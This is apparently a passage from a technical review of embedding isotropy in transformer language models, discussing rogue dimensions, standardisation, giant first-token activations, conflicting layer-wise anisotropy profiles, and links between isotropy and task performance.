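If cosine depends on only one to three coordinates, it represents the model fairly only if the model also depends on them. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between the coordinates' effects on cosine and on predictions was smaller in BERT.

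A huge coordinate in the last layer can have little effect on the model's predictions. The model scores each candidate word by a dot product with that word's output vector. If all the output vectors have about the same value in that coordinate, it adds about the same amount to every score. This barely changes the probabilities, which depend only on differences between scores. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, which wouldn't apply to lower layers, where other parts of the model still use the coordinate.

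Timkey and van Schijndel found that zeroing a rogue dimension still often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one did, though far less than its share of the cosine would suggest. Kovaleva and colleagues (2021), as summarised in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, zeroed outlying weights in BERT after training it for specific tasks, and performance fell significantly. When they zeroed the weights before that training, the model recovered most of the lost performance. The two studies intervened in different places, so they don't contradict each other, but Timkey and van Schijndel's result can't support the claim that rogue dimensions are useless throughout a model.

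Timkey and van Schijndel also plotted the highest-variance coordinate in each layer. Its value depended strongly on whether the token was a full stop and whether it came first in the input. In such a layer, a raw cosine between two words could partly measure punctuation and position.

### Standardising, and where subtracting the mean fails

Their preferred correction is standardisation. For each coordinate, subtract its mean over a corpus and divide by its standard deviation:

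z = (x − μ) / σ

Dividing each centred coordinate by its standard deviation gives every coordinate a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that, before this division, one of 768 coordinates is 20 above its mean for half the tokens and 20 below it for the other half, while each of the others has a variance of 1. After centring, every embedding has a squared length of about 400 + 767 = 1,167. Two tokens have a cosine of about 0.34 if they are on the same side of that coordinate's mean and about −0.34 if they are on opposite sides. The other 767 coordinates together typically change the cosine by only about 0.02. The average cosine is 0, as in an isotropic layer, but one coordinate largely determines nearly every cosine. Dividing that coordinate by its standard deviation of 20 gives it the same weight as the others.

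Timkey and van Schijndel tested the corrections against human ratings of how similar two words are, using 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. They represented each word by the average of its embeddings in 200 to 500 sentences.

| Correction | Effect on agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | Substantial gains in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Subtract the mean and delete the top seven principal axes | Generally effective, but poor in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 |
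| Compare the ranks of the coordinates instead of their values | Gains in every layer of every model, often smaller than those from the other two full corrections |
| Standardise | The most successful, with gains everywhere except in the early layers of BERT |

The rogue dimensions in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet have exceptionally high variance. Subtracting the mean made those layers look isotropic by average cosine, but one to three dimensions still determined which pairs were similar, as in the example. Deleting principal axes didn't fix the last layer of GPT-2 for any number of axes tested.

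After standardisation, the upper layers agreed with human ratings at least as well as the middle layers did. This suggests that the upper layers still contain information about word meaning, but that a few coordinates had dominated the cosine and masked it. Earlier studies had found that agreement drops sharply towards the top of the network and had concluded that the last layers lose this information.

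Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, extended the comparison to 19 encoders, including seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. In the nine encoders where a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, comparing ranks agreed with the reference labels better than cosine did, by 0.053 in rank correlation. In the other ten, the best alternative to cosine gained 0.001. Projecting out the dominant directions restored most of cosine's lost performance and nearly erased the advantage of ranks, though Parupudi concedes that it also removes whatever else lies in those directions. Multilingual BERT was among the ten encoders where cosine worked well, even though its average cosine was 0.61 in the multilingual study. This suggests that a high average cosine does little harm to rankings if no single coordinate dominates.

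Standardisation gives every coordinate the same variance, but the cloud can still be stretched in some directions because the coordinates can remain correlated. The covariance matrix with rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) already has equal variances, so standardising leaves it unchanged, and its IsoScore stays at 0.22. Standardisation also enlarges coordinates that hardly vary, including any that contain only noise. There is good evidence for standardising before comparing words. Standardising before measuring isotropy removes part of what the score should detect, so a paper that does this should also report the raw score.

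### One giant token

Rogue dimensions affect every token in a layer. Most recent language models also have massive activations, which are values thousands of times larger than normal in some coordinates of a few tokens. The affected token is usually the first in the input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the process in Qwen3-4B. The first token's vector is about as long as the others until layer 7, where it grows several hundredfold. It then keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers. The direction is also nearly the same for every input, even though the first token can be any word because Qwen3-4B has no special start token.

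Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that such a token forces some anisotropy measures to an extreme. They stack a text's token embeddings as the rows of a matrix, without describing any centring, and define anisotropy as σ₁² / Σσⱼ², where the σⱼ are the singular values. Let M be the squared length of the first token and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Then

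σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. The proof takes one step. σ₁² is the largest total of squared projections of the tokens onto any single direction, so it is at least the total for the first token's own direction. That total is M from the first token plus αR from the rest.

If the first token has length 100 and the other 99 tokens each have length 1, then M is 10,000 and R is 99. The anisotropy is at least 0.99, even if those 99 tokens are all at right angles to one another.

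In six models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, the start token's norm rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers. The entropy of the singular values, which is the logarithm of an uncentred effective rank, dropped at the same point. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the contribution of the first layer's feed-forward network to the start token in Llama 3 8B, the token's norm stayed within twice that of the other tokens, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

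That is strong causal evidence that one token produces the collapse in the score. They interpret the collapse as compression of the representation. But when the first token makes up nearly all of the matrix's squared length, the entropy contains almost no information about the other tokens, which may be as spread out as before. Computing the score again without the first token would show whether the other tokens are compressed too.

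*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar collapse in Evo, a model of DNA sequences. Measured isotropy fell sharply at layer 11, where token norms surged and the first token's influence grew. Because there was no intervention, this shows only that the changes coincided.

Other measures respond differently to the same token. The table uses ten tokens whose embeddings are all at right angles to one another. Nine have length 1, and the length of the tenth varies. The calculations exclude self-pairs.

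| Length of the tenth token | Mean cosine distance | Intra-sentence similarity | Mean-centred isotropy | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.28 | 1.08 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 1.0 |

Mean cosine distance doesn't change when the lengths of individual vectors change, because cosine ignores length. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) makes this point about cosine distance in general, but it no longer holds once a mean is subtracted.

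If one of a sentence's ten tokens has a vector far longer than the others, the sentence's mean vector is about a tenth of that giant vector. Subtracting the mean leaves the nine small tokens pointing in nearly the same direction, opposite to the giant. The 36 pairs of small tokens then have a cosine distance of about 0, and the nine pairs that include the giant have a distance of about 2. Mean-centred isotropy, the mean cosine distance after centring, is therefore about 18/45, or 0.4, even though the nine small tokens are as spread out as they were before centring.

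With one giant among n tokens, the score approaches 4/n, or 0.04 for a hundred tokens. More giants raise it. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found three tokens with massive activations, all pointing in nearly the same direction, in one input to a Llama-based speech recogniser. With k such giants among n tokens, the score approaches 4k(n − k) / (n(n − 1)). For ten tokens, that is 0.4 with one giant, 0.93 with three and 1.11, the maximum, with five.

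### A possible explanation for GPT-2

A first token with a very large vector may also explain why GPT-2's intra-sentence similarity is no higher than the average random cosine in most layers. Ethayarajh left the cause for future work.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine above 0.99, against 0.623 and 0.564 for tokens in other positions. First tokens therefore share a direction of their own. If the first token's vector in GPT-2 is also much longer than the rest, the sentence's mean vector points in nearly the same direction, and intra-sentence similarity is roughly the average cosine between each token and the first. Suppose the other tokens have a cosine of 0.6 with the first, about the same as random pairs have with each other. A ten-word sentence then scores (1 + 9 × 0.6)/10, or 0.64, and subtracting the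 random-pair baseline of 0.6 leaves 0.04. Ten unrelated words with vectors of equal length would score 0.8, leaving 0.2.

Nobody has measured that cosine of 0.6 for this purpose, so the explanation remains a conjecture, but one result supports it. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five most dominant coordinates, intra-sentence similarity rose steadily from layer to layer in GPT-2, as it did in the other models. Massive activations occupy only a few coordinates, so deleting those coordinates would also shorten a first token's very long vector. Recomputing Ethayarajh's scores without the first word of each sentence would test the explanation more directly.

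The models Trott and Rivière studied are probably less exposed to giant tokens, because BERT and its relatives normalise every layer's output, which keeps token vectors closer in length. But the learned scaling factors that follow normalisation can still enlarge single coordinates. BERT-type models also add special markers at the start and end of each sentence, and the study defines mean-centred isotropy over "all embeddings for a sentence". If the code counts the start marker, every short sentence includes a marker in the position where extreme values are most common. Running the analysis with and without the markers would show how much they affect the gap between multilingual and monolingual models.

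## How do the measures disagree from layer to layer?

Shared vectors, rogue dimensions and giant tokens affect some layers of a model more than others, and each measure responds to a different mix of them. A plot of isotropy by layer can therefore rise, fall or stay flat for the same model, depending on the measure. Some published profiles of GPT-2 put its most anisotropic layer at the top of the network, some put it in the middle, and others show no layer that stands out.

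### GPT-2 and BERT in the early studies

Later work disputed the layer-by-layer measurements that Ethayarajh published in 2019. He ran GPT-2, BERT and ELMo on sentences from the SemEval sentence-similarity contests of 2012 to 2016, kept the words that occurred in at least five contexts, and estimated the average cosine similarity between randomly sampled word representations in each layer. In GPT-2, the average stayed at roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose increasingly fast to almost 1 at layer 12. The averages for BERT and ELMo also tended to rise, with exceptions such as BERT's layer 11, which had a much higher average than its layer 12. He concluded that higher layers are generally more anisotropic.

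Rudman and colleagues found that IsoScore was roughly flat across the layers of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT (a smaller copy of BERT) on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It was below 0.18 in every layer of every model and did not fall significantly towards the top layer. In 768 dimensions, 0.18 corresponds to a participation ratio of about 139. According to Rudman and colleagues, GPT and GPT-2 scored so low that they don't isotropically use even one dimension. That can't be literally true, since the paper's formula always gives at least one.

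The two profiles are compatible because a longer mean vector raises the average cosine but does not change IsoScore. If the mean vector becomes about eight times longer and the variance stays the same, the average cosine rises from 0.6 to 0.99.

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, studied how the average squared length of the embeddings divides between mean and variance in the layers of several transformers. Embeddings moved away from the origin in deeper layers, and the variance was smaller where the mean vector was longer. They suspect layer normalisation is the cause, because if it holds the average squared length steady, the mean can grow only if the variance shrinks.

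IsoScore also changes little when it is already near zero, even if the participation ratio falls sharply. In 768 dimensions, a participation ratio of 10 gives a score of 0.012 and a ratio of 2 gives 0.001, so this fivefold drop looks flat on an axis from 0 to 1. The finding of "no significant decrease" is therefore weakest for GPT and GPT-2, whose scores were already close to zero.

Rudman and colleagues, who sampled 250,000 pairs, also found lower average cosines than Ethayarajh, who sampled 1,000, but sampling noise can explain little of that gap. Timkey and van Schijndel sampled 500,000 pairs and still found a jump from 0.64 in GPT-2's layer 11 to 0.885 in layer 12, although this steep rise ends lower than in Ethayarajh's plot. The remaining gap is more likely to come from differences in the text than from the number of pairs.

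### The partition score follows the longest vectors

Rajaee and Pilehvar plotted the partition score by layer on another set of sentence pairs. GPT-2's score fell steadily towards the upper layers, which agrees with Ethayarajh. RoBERTa's fell and then recovered, so its last layer was the most isotropic above the input. They also found GPT-2's input layer more isotropic than those of BERT and RoBERTa, and noted that this contradicts Ethayarajh. They explain the contradiction by arguing that cosine can miss anisotropy. In their plot of GPT-2 after cluster centring, the points lie along a horizontal line, so random pairs have an average cosine near zero even though the cloud is far from round.

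That is a weakness of the average cosine, but the partition score has one too. It is a ratio of sums of exponentials, and the token with the largest projection on a direction can outweigh all the others in such a sum. GPT-2 scored 5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴, or about e⁻³⁹⁹, and a single token with a projection of about 400 on one axis would be enough to produce that score. Changes in the score across layers therefore largely follow the length of the longest vectors, and vectors can grow without the cloud changing shape.

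Two other results in the paper fit this reading. First, subtracting the mean of the whole set lowered GPT-2's score further, to 2 × 10⁻²²⁰. A shared shift can't explain this, because removing it should raise the score. A few extreme tokens could, because centring lengthens a vector that lies on the opposite side of the origin from the mean. Second, in a separate experiment on the verbs of a sense-labelled corpus, GPT-2 scored 0.00002, the same as BERT. The comparison is loose, since the sets of tokens differ in size as well as in kind, but it suggests that a minority of tokens other than verbs produce the extremely small score. First tokens are obvious candidates, since English sentences seldom begin with a verb.

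### A bulge in the middle layers

GPT-2 is most anisotropic in its middle layers when anisotropy is measured as the share of variance on the first principal axis. Razzhigaev and colleagues computed this share after centring, on text from the English Wikipedia. In encoders, which read a whole text at once (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT), the share was about the same in every layer. In decoders, which predict the next token from the tokens so far, it followed a bell-shaped curve that peaked in the middle layers. This held for all the decoders tested, including GPT-2, GPT-J, Llama 2, Falcon-7B and OPT models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. At successive training checkpoints of BLOOM-3B and Pythia-2.8B, the curve grew and then levelled off.

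IsoScore would barely show such a bulge. Suppose the first axis holds 30% of the variance in one layer and 90% in another, with the rest spread evenly over the other 767 axes. The two layers have IsoScores of 0.013 and 0.0003, which both look like zero on a plot. Rudman and colleagues' flat line for GPT-2 and the bell-shaped curve could therefore describe the same layers.

Tokens with very long vectors may cause the bulge. If a batch of 4,096 embeddings, the smallest in the study, includes four first tokens with vectors 300 times as long as the rest, all pointing the same way, those four put about 99% of the variance on one axis. Qwen3-4B's first token stays that long through the middle layers, where the bulge appears. The flat profiles of BERT and its relatives also fit this explanation, since their normalisation leaves less room for such long vectors. Recomputing the profiles without first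 tokens would settle the question.

The encoder result is also relevant to Trott and Rivière, whose models all come from the BERT family, so the gap they saw widening in later layers is unlikely to be a by-product of the bulge in decoders.

### One average cosine, 3,477 axes or two

GPT-2's average random cosine climbs to a peak in the last layer, a pattern that once looked general but does not hold in several newer decoders. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (September 2026) plots this average for 21 models from five families, using 5,000 pairs per layer. In BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, it rises quickly after the input layer, stays on a long plateau and drops sharply in the last two layers. All 21 models exceed 0.85 at mid-depth. XGLM varies most, and its 4.5-billion-parameter version dips to 0.57 partway through.

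The study also counted how many principal axes hold 90% and 98% of the variance at one layer of each model. It used 10,000 tokens per language in ten languages.

| Model | Layer | Dimensions | Average random cosine | Axes for 90% | Axes for 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 10 | 1,024 | 0.86 | 2 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 19 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,015 | 1,702 |
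| OPT-6.7B | 19 | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2,144 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 10 | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 | 2 |

The counting method never returns fewer than two axes, so an entry of 2 means two or fewer. The study also chose layers by different criteria. For Qwen3, BLOOM and SmolLM3, it used the layer where one tool measured the most sharing between languages, and that tool measures a lot of sharing only where the variance has collapsed onto a couple of axes. For OPT and XGLM, where that tool measured almost no sharing, the study used the layer where another tool's measurement peaked. This choice favours collapsed layers in the first group, but it doesn't create the contrast between the groups, because XGLM needs thousands of axes in every layer, while the collapse in Qwen3 spans 19 to 23 consecutive layers, depending on the model's size.

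OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine because in both layers the mean vector is about ten times as long as a typical vector's distance from it. The way this scatter is divided among the axes doesn't affect the result.

The large count for OPT is compatible with the middle-layer bulge that Razzhigaev and colleagues also found in OPT, although the two seem to conflict. A layer that needs 2,144 axes for 90% of its variance and 3,477 for 98% can still have three quarters of its variance on the first axis, if the rest is spread thinly over thousands of others. Its participation ratio would then be below 2, and its IsoScore would be close to that of a line. The study leaves computing IsoScore to future work. The number of axes that hold 98% of the variance therefore doesn't establish whether a layer is isotropic, and neither does the average cosine.

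First tokens could also explain the collapse in Qwen3-8B. If one token in thirty has a vector 300 times as long as the others, more than 99.9% of the variance lies along the direction that separates those tokens from the rest. Their length barely affects the average cosine, though for it to stay at 0.99 the long vectors would have to point in roughly the same direction as the others. Long first-token vectors would also explain why the top axes of the collapsed layers (7 to 19 in BLOOM-7.1B, 1 to 28 in SmolLM3-3B) don't help a classifier identify a token's language, since an axis that only separates first tokens from the rest would carry no information about language. If a model's long vector belongs to a special start marker, leaving markers out of the analysis could remove the effect, which might account for part of the contrast between families.

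Models with the same architecture can collapse to different degrees. In BLOOM-560M, 20 axes account for 98% of the variance. Its instruction-tuned version has a ten-layer zone of collapse, and at the peak layer only two axes account for that share. In BLOOM-1.1B, the same tool's sharing score rose from 0.13 to 0.79 between training steps 10,000 and 100,000.

The results also depend on whether each data point is a token or a sentence average. Subtracting the layer's mean hardly changed the nearest-neighbour tool's scores on token embeddings, but it changed them on sentence averages by 0.043 on average and by as much as 0.127, with the largest shifts in the most anisotropic models. Averaging tokens raises the cosines between the resulting vectors, so a profile of sentence vectors overstates the anisotropy of their tokens.

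### Words from one sentence and words from many

A layer's average random cosine can fall while the words of each sentence stay as close together as before. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared BERT with variants of Sheared-Llama-1.3B, a cut-down version of Llama 2. The researchers enabled bidirectional attention in Llama, so each token could also draw on later ones, and in some variants they added contrastive training, which pulls matching texts together and pushes others apart.

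The cosine between random words jumped in the second layer of every Llama variant and then declined. In most variants it was then stable through the central layers and rose again towards the output. Bidirectional attention raised the cosines in every layer, although Feng and colleagues had expected it to lower them because BERT had looked less anisotropic than GPT-2. (The paper's conclusion states the reverse, but the introduction and the results section agree that anisotropy increased.) Of all the changes, contrastive training without labelled pairs lowered the cosines between random words the most, and contrastive training with labelled pairs raised them the most.

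Similarity between words of the same sentence followed a different pattern. It was not significantly lower in the Llama variant with unlabelled contrastive training than in the original Llama. In the late layers it was generally lowest in BERT, even though BERT's cosines between random words rise towards the top layers.

To see how this can happen, suppose each embedding is the sum of three unrelated parts: one shared by the whole layer, one shared by its sentence and one specific to that embedding.

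| Share of squared length | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Common to the layer | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Common to the sentence | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The token's own | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average cosine, random words | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average cosine, same sentence | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mean cosine distance | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Contrastive training on sentences would favour replacing a part shared by all word vectors with a part shared only within each sentence, because it rewards differences between sentences, not between neighbouring words. The average random cosine falls by two thirds, while mean cosine distance doesn't change. Mean-centred isotropy doesn't change either, because centring removes both shared parts. Measures computed within sentences, including all three in Trott and Rivière's study, can't detect this kind of change.

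### Cosine and IsoScore in the same models

Meyer and Buys computed average cosine and IsoScore in every layer of nine Llama, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, for 30 languages with very different amounts of text on the web. In most layers, languages with less data had higher average cosines. The pattern was much less regular for IsoScore. The table shows the rank correlation between a language's amount of web text and its score at five depths, for the largest model in each family. A negative correlation for cosine, or a positive one for IsoScore, means that languages with more data are more isotropic.

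| Model and measure | Input | 25% | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, cosine | −0.52 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.90 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IsoScore | 0.72 | −0.26 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 8B, cosine | −0.56 | −0.73 | −0.89 | −0.89 | −0.58 |
| Qwen3 8B, IsoScore | 0.45 | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.39 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B, cosine | −0.52 | 0.38 | −0.71 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
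| Gemma 3 12B, IsoScore | 0.30 | −0.27 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

In the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine ranks the languages almost perfectly by their amount of data, while IsoScore has no relation to the amount of data. The two measures agree in direction in all nine models only in the last layer.

The middle layers of Llama and Qwen also contain the giant tokens. If one axis holds nearly all the variance there, IsoScore is close to 0 for every language and its ranking of them is mostly noise. The cosine ignores vector length, so it can still tell the languages apart. Near the output, where the giant tokens no longer dominate, IsoScore could distinguish the languages again. Meyer and Buys don't test this, but they report that the IsoScore differences are too small to see easily in a plot.

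Gemma's cosine profile differs from the other models', staying high through most of the network and dropping sharply in the last layer. Meyer and Buys suggest that Gemma's normalisation before and after each sublayer may limit how much angles vary between layers, and that its larger vocabulary may require final embeddings that are easier to tell apart.

Their training experiments changed one measure at a time in the last layer. A penalty on cosine similarity lowered Qwen3 8B's average cosine by 0.691 and left IsoScore unchanged to three decimal places. A penalty based on IsoScore raised that score by 0.027 in Llama 3.1 8B but lowered the average cosine by only 0.049. The same training without a penalty lowered it by 0.020. The easiest way to satisfy a cosine penalty is to move the cloud's mean towards the origin, which leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. In both cases the other layers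 hardly changed, so a profile can differ greatly at the last layer while the rest of the model is nearly the same.

### A cliff in IsoScore

IsoScore can vary sharply between layers. Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, measured it while five models answered multiple-choice questions. It started at about 0.004 in the early layers, rose to a peak of about 0.012, then dropped sharply between adjacent layers. The drop came between layers 23 and 24 in Qwen3-8B, 16 and 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 18 and 19 in Mistral-7B. They located each drop partly by inspecting the curves, and some models had more than one. In 4,096 dimensions, scores of 0.004 and 0.012 correspond to participation ratios of about 17 and 50, so the changes are proportionally large even though they would be too small to see on an axis from 0 to 1.

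At the cliff, prompts with the same correct answer gathered into clusters. In Qwen3-8B, the silhouette score, which compares distances within groups to distances between them, rose from 0.02 to 0.27 in one layer. Such clusters are enough to cause the drop. For example, if the variance is 1 along each of 50 axes and 0 along the rest, the participation ratio is 50. If four answer groups then move apart, their centres span at most three dimensions. If this separation adds a variance of 10 to each of three axes, the participation ratio falls to 15.6, and IsoScore falls from 0.012 to 0.0036.

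By average cosine, the layer would become slightly more isotropic, although it would become much less isotropic by IsoScore. If the average cosine was 0.95 before the groups separated and the mean does not change, the extra variance lowers it to 0.92. Intrinsic dimension showed no matching sharp change in the study, which makes sense because each point's neighbourhood can stay the same when whole groups move apart.

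Coskun and colleagues measured only the last token of each prompt, so their figures are hard to compare with other profiles of the same model. In the multilingual study, two axes hold 98% of the variance in layer 14 of Qwen3-8B, which limits IsoScore to at most 0.0003. The last-token scores are more than ten times higher, even in early layers. A sample of last tokens leaves out every giant first token, which is one more reason to think the giant tokens cause the collapse. But prompts in one format probably all end with the same token, so this sample also lacks any variance from differences between words. Separating the two causes would require measuring both kinds of token in one study.

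### The profiles side by side

| Model | Measure | Trend from lower to upper layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Average random cosine | About 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then a climb to almost 1 | Ethayarajh |
| BERT | Average random cosine | Rises, but layer 11 is much higher than layer 12 | Ethayarajh |
| GPT, GPT-2, BERT, DistilBERT | IsoScore | Below 0.18 throughout, no significant fall | Rudman and colleagues |
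| GPT-2 | Partition score | Falls steadily, so less isotropic | Rajaee and Pilehvar |
| RoBERTa | Partition score | Falls, then recovers by the last layer | Rajaee and Pilehvar |
| GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and other decoders | Variance share of first axis | Highest in the middle | Razzhigaev and colleagues |
| BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT | Variance share of first axis | Roughly level | Razzhigaev and colleagues |
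| BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3, SmolLM3 | Average random cosine | Quick rise, long plateau, sharp drop in the last two layers | *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* |
| Sheared-Llama-1.3B | Average random cosine | Jump in layer 2, decline, level middle, rise at the end | Feng and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 | Average random cosine | High in most layers, dramatic drop in the last | Meyer and Buys |
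| Five decoders, last prompt token | IsoScore | About 0.004, peak near 0.012, then a sudden drop | Coskun and colleagues |

### Is anisotropy inherent to self-attention?

Whether transformers have to be anisotropic also depends on which layers one looks at. Godey and colleagues used average cosines across the layers of text, speech and image models to argue that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention, the operation by which each token gathers information from others. They propose that adding a common vector to all the inputs would help a layer attend sharply to particular tokens. Self-attention gives each pair of tokens a score and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, which concentrates the weight on a few tokens when the scores differ widely. A common vector can make the scores differ more.

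Machina and Mercer (2024) replied in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the larger Pythia models are counterexamples. Like Godey and colleagues, they use isotropy in the directional sense, defining it as an even distribution around the origin. They trace the isotropy of these models to the final layer normalisation, a rescaling step at the end of the network, which training had adjusted so that it spreads the embeddings out.

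An isotropic output layer is enough to refute the claim that every layer of every transformer is anisotropic, but it is much weaker evidence about the layers below. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the variance in Pythia-2.8B's internal layers became more concentrated on one axis during training. That is a different sense of anisotropy, and Pythia-2.8B may not be among the isotropic models, but the finding gives no reason to expect isotropy in lower layers. Other model families also change most at the end of the network. In BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, the average cosine drops sharply there after a plateau like the one Godey and colleagues described.

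The proposed mechanism explains why a shared shift is useful but doesn't show that a model needs one. The Llama experiments give some weak support to both sides. Letting tokens attend in both directions raised the cosines in every layer, so attention matters, although the extra training that came with this change could also have had an effect. Unlabelled contrastive training then lowered the cosines, so the training objective matters too. The most useful missing measurement is the average random cosine in every layer of the large Pythia models, with the last layer measured both before and after the final normalisation.

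## Do isotropy scores predict how well a model performs?

Isotropy scores often correlate with performance, but the correlation is usually weak once a study accounts for model size and training settings, and its direction depends on the task. More isotropic embeddings tend to do better on tasks that compare texts by cosine similarity but worse on classification. The study that compared mean-centred isotropy, mean cosine distance and intra-sentence similarity also found a small link, which sentence length may partly explain.

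### Ambiguous words in 24 encoders

Trott and Rivière tested how well models separate the meanings of ambiguous words. They used 672 pairs of short English sentences and 812 pairs of Spanish ones. The sentences in each pair share an ambiguous word, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", and people had rated how related the word's meanings are. Ten of the models are English-only, ten are Spanish-only, and four are multilingual: multilingual BERT, multilingual DistilBERT and two sizes of XLM-R.

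They scored every layer of every model in the same way.

1. Run both sentences of a pair through the model and take the ambiguous word's embedding from each.
2. Compute the cosine distance between the two embeddings.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the human ratings from the distances, using all the pairs in a dataset.
4. Record R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the line explains.

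No model predicted the ratings better than people's ratings agreed with one another. Trott and Rivière fitted a regression to these R² values, with terms for model size, layer depth, language and whether the model was multilingual. Multilingual models scored 0.16 lower than monolingual models of equal size. When the regression used only each model's best layer, the gap was 0.22.

Comparing models at equal size makes the multilingual penalty look larger than the gap between a multilingual model and its direct English relative. Multilingual BERT has about 178 million parameters and the English version has 108 million, but both have 12 layers, and nearly all the extra parameters are in the larger vocabulary table. The regression raises the expected R² by 0.09 for each unit of log size, so these extra parameters offset part of the penalty. If the logarithm is natural, a multilingual model's R²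 is about 0.10 lower than its English relative's.

The paper examines three possible causes. The first is mean-centred isotropy, which was 0.02 lower in multilingual models (standard error 0.004), and the gap widened by a further 0.01 with depth. The second is attention from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, which was weaker in multilingual models for Spanish but not for English. The third is tokenisation, as multilingual models split words into several tokens more often in both languages.

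Trott and Rivière compared regressions to find out which of these best predicts R². They used AIC, a measure of fit that adds a penalty of 2 for every extra term (lower is better). Isotropy alone barely improved on a baseline of model size and layer depth, and did about as well as a term for whether the model was multilingual. Attention and token count improved the AIC by more than 78.

In a regression on isotropy, the number of tokens in the ambiguous word, and attention to the disambiguating word, higher isotropy predicted better disambiguation (coefficient 1.2, standard error 0.27). Each extra token lowered the predicted R² by 0.58. More attention to the disambiguating word predicted slightly worse performance, the opposite of the expected effect.

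Isotropy has the largest coefficient, 1.2, but it matters less than the number of tokens per ambiguous word, the other factor that worked as expected. If the regression used raw units, the isotropy gap of 0.02 corresponds to a loss of only 0.024 in R², while the 0.23 extra tokens per ambiguous word correspond to a loss of 0.13, most of the 0.16 penalty.

Adding a term for multilingual status to this regression made the AIC worse, and Trott and Rivière conclude that the three factors account for the multilingual penalty. That is reasonable, but the test is weak. In an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit, one useless term can raise the AIC by at most 2. Only four of the 24 models are multilingual, and the regression already gives each model its own intercept, which can absorb part of any difference between the multilingual models and the rest.

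A narrow cone doesn't necessarily make meanings harder to tell apart, at least in this test. If a longer shared mean shrinks all the cosine distances by the same factor, the fitted line becomes steeper and R² stays the same. A narrower cone can lower R² only by changing the relative distances between pairs. Mean-centred isotropy also doesn't detect the width of the cone.

If the code leaves out self-pairs, the extra tokens in multilingual models could produce most of the 0.02 gap, and the regression used to estimate the gap has no term for sentence length. The combined regression includes the tokens of the ambiguous word but not those of the rest of the sentence, so the isotropy coefficient may partly reflect how the tokeniser splits the other words.

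Mean cosine distance and intra-sentence similarity give better evidence that a sentence's tokens occupy a narrower cone in the multilingual models, because longer sentences can't explain those differences. But Trott and Rivière used only mean-centred isotropy to predict performance, so their study doesn't link the other two measures to disambiguation. Repeating the regression with mean cosine distance, or with self-pairs counted in mean-centred isotropy, would be an easy check.

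Trott and Rivière call their analyses correlational. They suggest that differences in tokenisation might cause the differences in isotropy, or that an unmeasured factor might cause the whole penalty. They propose changing isotropy directly to see whether disambiguation improves.

### 108 models trained for comparison

Published models differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of geometry. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni and colleagues therefore trained their own small models, following the design of OLMo, an open language model. They trained 18 versions at each of six sizes, from 4 million to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings, and varied the batch size, weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), learning rate, final learning rate and amount of training text.

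They measured two sets of vectors, the unembedding matrix and the last-layer representations. The unembedding matrix is a fixed table of weights with one vector for each vocabulary entry, which the model multiplies by a hidden state to score possible next tokens. The last-layer representations are the hidden states of the final token in each input, and they are the token embeddings that other isotropy research mostly studies.

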